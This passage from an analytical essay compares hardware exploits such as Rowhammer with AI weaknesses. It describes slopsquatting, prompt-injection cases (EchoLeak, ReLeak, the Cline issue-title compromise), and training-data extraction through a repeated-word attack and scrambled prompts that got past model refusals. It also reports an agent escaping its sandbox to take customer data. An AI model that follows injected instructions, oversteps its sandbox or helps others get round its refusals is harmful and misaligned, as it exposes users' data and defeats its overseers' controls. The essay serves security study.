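A count in a message queue looks even less privileged than a page table entry. It became a way into the kernel because a driver with full rights relied on it. The group proposes that the driver treat everything from the card as untrusted, which would not remove the flipped bits but would close this route from the card to the kernel.

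All these attacks required ECC to be off. That was realistic, since ECC can slow a card by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, and according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, enabling ECC had stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this defence as well. Earlier attacks spent much of their time hammering decoy rows to distract the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor hammers the rows that cause the flips more often than the decoys, and on the most vulnerable card it caused about 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer had on an A6000. ECC can repair one flip in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three may cause it to "repair" the data wrongly and carry on. Two flips can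 also be enough, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting them, and the attacking program can use the corrupted entry in the meantime.

| Attack | What the flip corrupts | What the attacker gains | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Model weights | Ruins another user's model | Off | Not involved |
| GDDRHammer | Page table entry | All GPU and host memory | Off | Off |
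| GeForge | Page directory entry | All GPU and host memory | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | Page table entry | All GPU memory, administrator rights on the host | Off | On or off |
| GPUThor | Page table entry | Administrator rights, or a crashed GPU | On | On |

GPUHammer and GPUBreach used the same model of card, and GPUBreach reused GPUHammer's code for causing bit flips. GPUBreach achieved far more because its flips hit a more powerful target. This strongly supports the objection's claim that a hardware exploit needs a privileged target.

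### The objection that an answer is only text

Critics can object that a chatbot's wrong answer is a string of characters on a screen. The processor does not use it as a memory address, and no driver copies it into the kernel. On this view, a false date or an invented quotation gives nobody new power, so even an error that crossed a trust boundary would have nothing to corrupt on the other side.

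This is true of the text by itself, but it is just as true of the number 17 in the driver's message queue. To show that a wrong answer is harmless, a critic has to show that nobody with useful permissions will act on it, or that an attacker cannot profit when somebody does. That is easy for most wrong answers, but much harder when the answer names software to install.

### Invented package names

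Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish a package there under any name not already taken. A programmer installs a package by typing a short command that contains its name. The package's code then runs on the programmer's computer, either during installation or when a program first uses it, normally with the same permissions as the programmer.

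Language models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist. Usually the installation just fails. But an attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious code under one of them. Anyone who then installs the package on a model's suggestion will run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

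Attackers exploited mistaken names long before language models wrote code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) traces slopsquatting back to typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name one or two letters away from a real package's name and waits for someone to mistype the real one. Birsan disclosed a related attack in 2021, in which the attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses only internally, and the company's tools may fetch the public package by mistake. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* says an invented package name becomes "an installation request rather than a textual claim".

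Invented package names are more useful to an attacker if models produce them often and repeat the same ones. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured both in *We Have a Package for You!*. They used 16 models, including versions of GPT-4 and freely downloadable models such as CodeLlama, to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They then checked the recommended packages against the registries. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

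To measure repetition, the group took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43 percent came up in all ten runs and 39 percent did not come up again. So an attacker can ask the same question several times and keep only the names that recur, much as a Rowhammer attacker tests memory for bits that flip reliably. The test probably overstates the attacker's chances, because it repeated each prompt exactly. A victim would ask in their own words, and the attack works only if they get the same name.

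The models in that study are now old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* runs the same prompts as a 2024 baseline study on leading models of 2026 and reaches the conclusion in its title. Smaller models that programmers run on their own computers also still make the mistake. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested such models on 300 prompts with a system designed to catch bad package names, and the code was free of them in 76 percent of runs.

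Raj and Sahu's system first looks up each name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier trained on features of the name and the package's registry entry judges whether it is suspicious. Half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`. A person could easily make the same mistake, because programs refer to a popular imaging library as PIL but its package is called Pillow. A lookalike is not necessarily malicious, so this finding does not mean that attackers had registered half of these names.

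The obvious precaution of checking that a package exists before installing it has a weakness. While a name is unregistered, trying to install it fails and does no harm. Once an attacker has registered it, the package exists and the check passes. The check therefore protects a programmer only if they also examine who published the package and what it contains.

### Whose privilege the attacker uses

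In slopsquatting, the attacker doesn't touch the model or the victim's conversation with it. The trust boundary lies between strangers who publish code and the programmer's computer, and the privileged target is whatever that computer can access. Nothing happens if a student reads a package name the model invented and closes the window, but if a developer installs the attacker's package of that name on a machine that holds a company's passwords, the attacker may get them. The model's answer could be the same in both cases, with only the reader's permissions and actions differing.

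Typosquatting works the same way. A typing mistake has no privileges, and almost all are harmless. But criminals can make money from the few that people make in installation commands, because the installer acts on them with its user's permissions and so becomes a confused deputy for whoever published the package.

Registries that let strangers claim names and people who install code without looking at it both contribute to slopsquatting. But unlike the possible script attack through Eurostar's chatbot, slopsquatting also depends on the model's own error, because hardly anyone would otherwise look for a package under the name it invented. Developers class invented facts of all sorts as unreliability, but an invented package name gives an attacker a way to run code on other people's computers.

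So it is a mistake to dismiss a quirk just because text has no privileges. Invented package names are a good example from AI in support of the weak conclusion, but they do much less for the strong one. An invented package name is dangerous because a stranger can claim it and its readers tend to act on it with real permissions. Invented web addresses share both features to some extent, since anyone can register an unused domain and put a malicious page there. An attacker can't register a wrong date, and if one published a paper under a title that a model had invented, readers who looked it up would only find more text.

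A processor uses a corrupted page table entry immediately, whereas a programmer can read a package name and find out who published the package before installing it. That protection depends on the programmer's attention, and it disappears when an agent installs software unasked.

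## How agents and tools create boundaries around a model

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, so other software carries out what the model writes by sending a message, running a command or changing a file. Defenders of the Rowhammer comparison can use agents to answer the objection. A chatbot alone with its user may have no trust boundary to cross and nothing valuable within reach, but an agent often reads text written by strangers while working with its user's permissions. If it follows an instruction in that text, a stranger has used the user's permissions. Constantin (2026) makes a broad version of this reply in *AI agent security*, arguing that once a model has someone's mail, calendar and the power to act, its mistakes go from embarrassing to exploitable.

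That claim covers mistakes in general, but most of the evidence concerns one kind, *prompt injection*, in which a model working for one person treats text from an outside party as an instruction.

### The confused deputy

The agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy. It uses its legitimate powers for somebody who lacks them, as the processor did in the PThammer attack. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the software architect Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

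Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to a file they named. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, and the operators had given it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file and the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

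Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its operators, and no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. He proposed replacing file names with *capabilities*, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer with no right to alter the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

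Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when its authors wrote it. It became dangerous when the operators granted the extra permission. Something similar happens with language models. If a web page contains an instruction to answer in rhyme and a chatbot without tools follows it, a user who wanted a summary gets a poem. Once a developer connects the model to the user's mail, an attacker can exploit the same behaviour, although the model hasn't changed.

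### Why a prompt is not like a database query

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is dangerous to assume prompt injection is a new form of SQL injection, an older attack. Many web developers make this assumption.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds each query by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to copy or change everything in the database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

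A language model does not separate instructions from data the way a database can. Its developer's instructions, the user's request and any message from a stranger all reach it as one sequence of text, and it predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the application, and nothing inside the model marks that sentence as data rather than an instruction. Developers can label outside text, train models to give it less weight or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they do not create the missing separation.

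For this reason David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy did, but they may never be able to fix prompt injection completely. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and developers adopted safer habits only after a decade of breaches. The NCSC worries that companies now building models into most of their applications will go through a similar wave of breaches, without a fix comparable to parameterised queries.

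This makes agents look more dangerous but less like memory chips. Rowhammer was valuable to attackers because it broke a rule of how memory is supposed to work. The model has no such internal rule for a prompt to break. The stranger's sentence arrives by the normal route and the model processes it in the normal way, so an engineer looking for the equivalent of a leaky cell would not find one. The attack crosses a boundary outside the model, between the people who may send someone a message and the person who owns the mailbox. Whether the model or the application is at fault is a separate dispute.

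Prompt injection also has a different history. The people who coined the term in 2022 were already describing a security vulnerability, so it is a poor example of a glitch that everyone dismissed until an attacker exploited it.

### Testing the three conditions on a mail assistant

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An email assistant can easily have all three. Suppose it can search the user's whole mailbox, read new messages from strangers, and send replies without asking the user. A stranger could then send a message telling the assistant to look something up in the mailbox and reply with it. When the user next asks for help with new mail, the assistant reads the message and may follow the instruction.

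This case meets all three conditions from the hardware record. The trust boundary lies between the stranger, who may write to the user, and the user's mail, which the stranger may not read. The mail is a privileged target because it could contain contracts or password-reset links. The attack is repeatable, at least in that the stranger can send another message if the first fails.

If the assistant reads only what its user has written, the boundary condition fails because no outsider can influence the model, even though the mailbox is still private and the model is just as easy to mislead. This restriction is harder to arrange than it sounds, because a colleague may forward a stranger's message or attach a stranger's document.

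If the assistant can read and reply to strangers' messages but cannot see the rest of the mailbox, it has no secret to disclose, so a stranger who takes control of the reply gets back only what they sent. But being able to send mail from someone's address is itself a privilege, as shown by the customer-service bot that sent a phishing message from its own company's address. The target condition therefore fails completely only if the assistant can write to nobody except the person it is answering.

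Finally, suppose the assistant can read everything but send nothing. The stranger's text can still affect the assistant's answer, and may even cause it to include private mail, but the answer goes only to the user, who was already entitled to read that mail. The stranger can't obtain it. The stranger can still try to mislead the user, perhaps through a summary that gives the wrong bank account for a payment, but this works only if the user acts on it.

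None of these changes makes the model less likely to follow the stranger's instruction next time. Repeatability depends largely on the model, while the boundary and the target depend on what a developer has connected to it. A critic who says that a quirk crosses no boundary is therefore describing one deployment, and the claim may stop being true as soon as the user connects another account.

### EchoLeak and the ways out of Copilot

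It is also hard to be sure that an assistant cannot send data out. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read its user's mail and files but could not send email by itself. Security researchers at Aim Labs nevertheless found that an outsider could extract private data by sending the user one message. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

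In the attack described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker's email resembled an ordinary business request to a human reader, so it got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. Nothing happened until the user asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material, found the email along with the user's own documents, and followed the email's instructions to put confidential details into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer.

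Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The chat window loaded images automatically, so the user did not have to click on anything. Another rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The service fetched the attacker's address, which contained the confidential details, and so delivered them to the attacker's server.

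The Teams service was a classic confused deputy, and the attack needed it as much as it needed the model's mistake. Rowhammer attacks also depended on the surrounding system, since a flipped bit was of little use until the attacker could get the kernel to place a page table at that location in memory.

In EchoLeak, a stranger's text entered a company's internal system and could reach anything that Copilot had retrieved for the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs (2025) knew of any customer who had lost data. Aim Labs also said that, as far as it knew, customers could not have prevented the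 attack through any setting or precaution.

Researchers have since found other ways to get data out. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected people who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. In June 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, which it gave the maximum severity score of 10. TechRadar quotes the researchers who found it as saying that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had relayed the data, much as Teams had in EchoLeak.

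Three more ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot became public in December 2026 under the name ReLeak. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that each began with an email the victim did not need to open, and that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November. Researchers developed the attacks and knew of no real victims, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign".

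This record fits the NCSC's argument well. Microsoft has kept closing routes through which data could leak, but the model still tends to follow instructions in other people's text. The record is much weaker evidence of harm, because researchers seem to have found the flaw before attackers did in every one of these cases.

### The Cline release

In February 2026 an intruder reached users of Cline, an open-source programming tool, several weeks after a researcher had reported the likely way in. Cline's developers manage its code on the website GitHub. In December 2025 they set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports submitted there. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), an attacker could therefore write a report title that led the agent to run the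 attacker's code.

Cline let the agent read the project's code and write on bug reports, but not publish software. But the agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published a new test version every night. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load these and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline. GPUBreach got around a restriction in much the same way, by corrupting a message queue that the graphics card shared with a more powerful program.

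The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. His *Clinejection* describes several further attempts to reach the company before he published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm registry credential. On 17 February someone used the one that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

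That version, which was available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline called the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. Still, thousands of people may have received software they had not asked for, with wide access to their computers, and the attacker could have used the same credential to publish something far worse.

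Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache around the start of February, and considers the agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder used it. If so, a stranger used text on a public web page to get into a company's release system and reach a credential that thousands of users relied on. This incident is the best example in support of the reply, because it involved a real intruder and real, if limited, harm.

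### One mistake or many

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ReLeak and the probable route into Cline all depend on the same mistake. Two findings from July 2026 also involve it. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in a Microsoft development service could make coding agents fetch sensitive data with a developer's permissions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The websites are evidence that people are attempting such attacks, but not that any agent paid.

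Some attacks on agents do not involve a mistake by the model. Constantin's first example is Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages. The extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was genuine, so another extension could forge a click and have Claude read the user's mail. The missing check was an ordinary programming error, and would have been one no matter which program read the mail.

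The growing list of attacks on agents supports the strong conclusion less than its length suggests, because many of the exploits rely on the same few quirks. A model's tendency to miscount the letters in a word, for example, does not become useful to a thief when the model gains access to someone's email.

Permissions can still make other quirks worth examining as security risks. Suppose an agent pays invoices and sometimes misreads figures in crowded tables. This is a nuisance while a clerk checks every payment, but if the agent pays unsupervised, a dishonest supplier might learn which layouts make it read a larger sum. The supplier's document would then cross a boundary by affecting how the company's money is spent, without any injected instructions. Whether the misreading became an exploit would depend on how well the supplier could predict it.

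### When nobody is attacking

Agents can also do serious damage without an attacker. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old files and it deletes the company's live database. The company may lose more than Cline did, and the agent could cause that loss only because it had permission to delete things. This is an accident, not an exploit, because nobody used the mistake to obtain anything. Tymshare also lost data, but in that case a customer who had no right to alter the billing file altered it through the compiler.

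Agents can also leak confidential data by accident. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots in public repositories, some of them showing customer records. No attacker caused this. But once it is known that agents do this repeatedly, people with no influence over them can search for the images, just as a slopsquatter can wait for a model to invent a package name.

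Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) describes a case that came to light in November 2026, in which an agent built for security testing took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company. A researcher told the company that the agent had been running a benchmark and had escaped from its isolated test environment. The agent crossed a real boundary through gaps in WorkOS's security, but according to the researcher, no person intended the intrusion or exploited the agent's misbehaviour to cause it.

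These incidents are good reasons to be careful with agents, but they don't support the claim that quirks become exploits. People who cite them alongside EchoLeak are treating two different risks as one.

### What limiting permissions achieves

Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed models still lack the dangerous combination of capabilities. The combination is certainly not rare, since Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Counting products would be misleading anyway, because the risk also depends on which accounts each user connects. A stranger's email threatens someone who has connected a mailbox full of contracts, but not someone who uses the same assistant with no accounts connected.

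Limiting what an agent can do works even if the model remains easy to mislead. David C recommends a rule, which emerged from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. While reading a stranger's message, a mail assistant could then not search the mailbox, because the stranger couldn't. Ordinary software would enforce the limit, so the model could not exceed it, whatever the message said.

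The rule makes agents less useful. People want a mail assistant to check the calendar when a stranger asks about a meeting, and the rule forbids this. Asking the user to approve each action is a compromise, but it depends on the user's attention, and many people will switch it off. The security firm that found the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome raised its severity rating from high to critical for users who had let the extension act without asking.

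Cline sensibly gave its agent no permission to publish software, but this limit failed because the agent could change files that a more privileged job would later load. Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's ability to run commands, which would have blocked the first step. The rest of the advice concerned parts of the system without a model: jobs that hold publishing credentials should not load files from a shared cache, and test versions should have credentials that cannot publish the real product.

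## Memorized training data as something to steal

A second reply to the objection is that a model may contain something worth stealing even if it has no tools and reads only its user's messages. Language models store some of their training text in their weights in a form that people can recover from the output, which is called *memorization*. If the stored text includes material that users have no right to see, a trust boundary separates users from the people who supplied it, and the weights are a privileged target. On this view, someone alone with a chatbot is not always like a program confined to its own memory.

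### How memorization arises and how researchers measure it

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next *token* (a word or part of a word) in each training text more probable. The model improves mostly by learning general patterns of language, but the same adjustments can also store a particular passage, especially one that appears many times in the data. Larger models memorize more, and so do models trained on the same data several times. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of training sequences, but these are averages for particular models and methods.

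Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that memorization is a fact about the weights, whereas *extraction* happens only when the model produces the text. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Text that passes is called *discoverably memorized*.

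An attacker usually doesn't have the training text to prompt with. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore call a passage *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. They prompted one open model, GPT-Neo 6B, with random snippets of Wikipedia until it had generated several hundred billion tokens. The output contained 35 percent of the passages they already knew to be discoverably memorized.

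Both definitions give a yes or no for each passage, although a model that samples its output may produce the passage on one try and not on the next. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead call a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if the probability that it appears at least once in *n* tries is *p* or more. In one of their examples, a model using random sampling has a 16.2 percent chance of completing a 50-token passage correctly on each try. Its chance of doing so at least once is about 65 percent in six tries and about 95 percent in seventeen. Software that always picks the most probable token would never produce this passage, because the 37th token is only the model's second choice.

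A short match proves little, since a good model can guess the end of a common phrase. To measure how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. It completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54 percent of the training passages, but also for about 1.84 percent of the new ones, which it could not have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was predictable text. At 50 tokens, or about 37 words, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

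The same group found that most memorized text may be out of an attacker's reach. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of the earlier book. But an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage would recover only 12.3 percent of that book word for word. At a thousand attempts a second, the least probable memorized passages would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to call text extractably memorized only if a realistic number of queries would produce it.

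### The word that ChatGPT could not keep repeating

In mid-2023, ChatGPT appeared to leak almost none of its training data. Nasr and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, the kind of random prompts that had made other models leak theirs, and collected 50 million tokens of answers. Only 0.02 percent of those tokens belonged to a 50-token passage copied from public web text, compared with 0.85 percent for a closely related model without the chat training.

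The team found the leak by accident. According to their account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr was working on a different attack on 11 July when ChatGPT began behaving very strangely after a prompt that included "say poem poem poem". The team didn't understand why until 31 July, when they compared the output with a public dataset and found long matches.

One attack asks ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. ChatGPT repeats it several hundred times and then *diverges* into other text. Most of this text is nonsense, but some is training data. The attack works only with single-token words, and some work far better than others. The word "company" produced training text over 164 times as often as "know".

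To distinguish memorized training data from text the model had made up, the team combined four large public collections of web text into a 9-terabyte dataset. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in that dataset. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others came from novels, program code and research papers. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9 percent contained memorized details. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte of text.

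They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. By then OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated a single token many times, and 404 Media soon reported, in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words Forever*, that the request itself violated the terms of service. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe how security staff at Dropbox, the file storage company, got around this filter by repeating strings of two tokens. One such string made GPT-3.5 reproduce the manual of a programming tool, and another made GPT-4 recite part of the Book of Genesis. Dropbox reported this to OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and five days later the filter blocked those prompts too.

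*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explained the failure in open models such as LLaMA 2. These models give the first token of any text an unusually large share of their attention, which helps them write fluently. An early layer marks that token, but it cannot distinguish it from a long run of identical tokens, so it marks the repeated ones too, which disrupts the output. The researchers built a correction that stopped this without harming performance on other tasks. They also caused the same failure with tokens that were only similar to one another, which a filter for repetition would miss.

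### The likeness to Rowhammer

A typical jailbreak is recognisably an attack, but a prompt to repeat one word over and over asks for nothing secret, and when the model fails at it, the failure looks like a glitch. In April 2023, Dropbox found that repeated text could make ChatGPT ignore its instructions. The company treated this as a security flaw but took the strange answers for hallucinations, meaning things the model had made up. Nasr and colleagues note that other researchers came across the repetition failure in early August and, like the team itself at first, did not realise that the output was training data.

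The history is also similar to Rowhammer's. By 2021, researchers had extracted some 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so specialists knew that language models could leak training text. In both cases, the exploit came when somebody connected things that specialists already knew. This is probably the AI example that best supports the weak conclusion.

Unlike a Rowhammer attacker, who can choose a useful bit in advance, someone who asks the model to repeat "poem" can't choose which passage comes out. Over 93 percent of the memorized passages in the study appeared only once, so the method was poorly suited to finding a particular person's phone number. It was also less general than Rowhammer, which affected memory from several manufacturers. In 2023, Nasr's team knew of no other commercial model on which their attack worked.

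Later methods rely less on a single quirk. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks like the repeated-word attack often have limited success. Ko and colleagues instead search systematically for inputs that make a model as uncertain as possible about what comes next, and they find memorized text in various models.

### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe trying to extract 13 particular books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, usually part of the first sentence or two, and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply was close enough to the book's text, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7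 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many scrambled versions of the instruction, with altered capitals and symbols in place of letters, until one worked.

Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The cost is for the stage after the first successful reply.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Scrambled prompts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
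| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

These measurements are strict because they count only passages of at least 100 nearly identical words in the right order. The procedure failed at the first step on a control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained. However, most attempts on the other books recovered 10 percent or less, even though the researchers picked books that another model was known to have memorized heavily. The figures come from each model's best run, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by safety.

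These four models are now old, but newer models still memorize training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions almost word for word.

Another route is *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of text, which several developers sell as a service. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from models such as ChatGPT. They used two attacks that undo a model's chat training, one of which worked by fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 or 90 percent of some copyrighted books. The share of *Life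 of Pi* that GPT-4o reproduced rose from about 5 percent to 52 percent.

Cooper rejects these headline figures. The score counts any run of five matching words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages the model was supposed to recall, and a capable model could produce many five-word matches from such a summary without having memorized anything. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20 and 51 percent even though no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words. The study also lacked the obvious control, a book published after the models' training.

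Cooper co-wrote much of the research behind the stricter standard, including the 2023 ChatGPT study and the one on commercial models, and so is not neutral. But the score's definition plainly sets a five-word minimum, and the objection to that minimum is sound. Some of the fine-tuned models' output was certainly memorized, including one unbroken passage of around 460 words, but it is unknown how much of the rest was.

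### Telling a secret from an invention

Nasr's team could confirm that a passage was memorized only by finding it in public text, so anyone could have downloaded the 10,000 passages they counted. If ChatGPT had produced a paragraph from a private document, the method would not have counted it. The team also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in their own dataset. The other 344 may have been invented or may have come from sources that a web search does not cover, and the team could not tell which from the search.

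A model can invent convincing text. In one experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with a sword fight in the snow between the right characters, in roughly the right style, but no passage was close enough to the novel to count as memorized. The researchers could check the output against the book, whereas a thief seeking an unpublished manuscript would have nothing to compare it with. The same difficulty arose when DeepSeek claimed that a reported leak of its system prompt was invented.

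Statistical tests help somewhat. Nasr and colleagues compared how predictable each output was to the model with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and considered this accurate enough to identify memorized text without the training data. But such tests work best on long passages, and the secrets most useful to a criminal, such as passwords and card numbers, are short. A ten-token match was weak evidence of memorization even on Wikipedia.

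An attacker can check some of these secrets more simply. Hayes and colleagues point out that a criminal can verify a phone or card number by other means, so a model that produces the right number after several wrong ones may be almost as useful as one that gets it right the first time. Wrong answers are not always common, either. Among the ChatGPT outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones, at least where the details also appeared in public text. A sentence from a medical record or a merger plan is much harder to check because the attacker can't confirm it on a website.

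### Which text lies behind a boundary

Memorized text from public web pages does not count as something to steal. Anyone who extracts a software manual or a chapter of Genesis has bypassed the model's chat training, but only to get text they could have found with a search engine.

It is less clear whether extracting personal details counts as theft. The email signature that ChatGPT produced in the 2023 study was already on the web, but it belonged to a real person who had no say in its use. Repeating it may harm that person, particularly if they have since deleted the page, because its text remains in the model's weights. Still, a user who could have read the page has not gained access to anything that was closed to them. A user does gain such access if the details came from a source they could never have opened, such as a private message.

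The dispute over memorized books is about copying, not secrecy. Anyone can buy or borrow *Harry Potter*, so a user who extracts it from a model learns nothing confidential, but they may get a copy without paying for it, which matters in court. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, then under appeal, that text memorized in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. Judges in two American cases found that training on books can be fair use, but noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their work. Extraction is seldom an attractive way to steal a book. The nearly complete copy from Claude cost about $120, far more than the book. Gemini's cost $2.44, but almost a quarter of the text was missing or altered.

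Copyright legally limits what people may do with a text, and a developer that filters out long quotations enforces that limit on behalf of authors. The filter resembles a content policy more than a trust boundary, because it applies to every user, including those who own the quoted book.

Private data used for fine-tuning is the strongest case for the reply. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' letters and offers it to the public as an advice service. The public may use the model but may not read the letters, so anyone who extracts a letter from it has crossed a trust boundary and obtained privileged information from a chatbot that has no tools. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues observe in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) that developers increasingly train models on health records, financial records and users' conversations.

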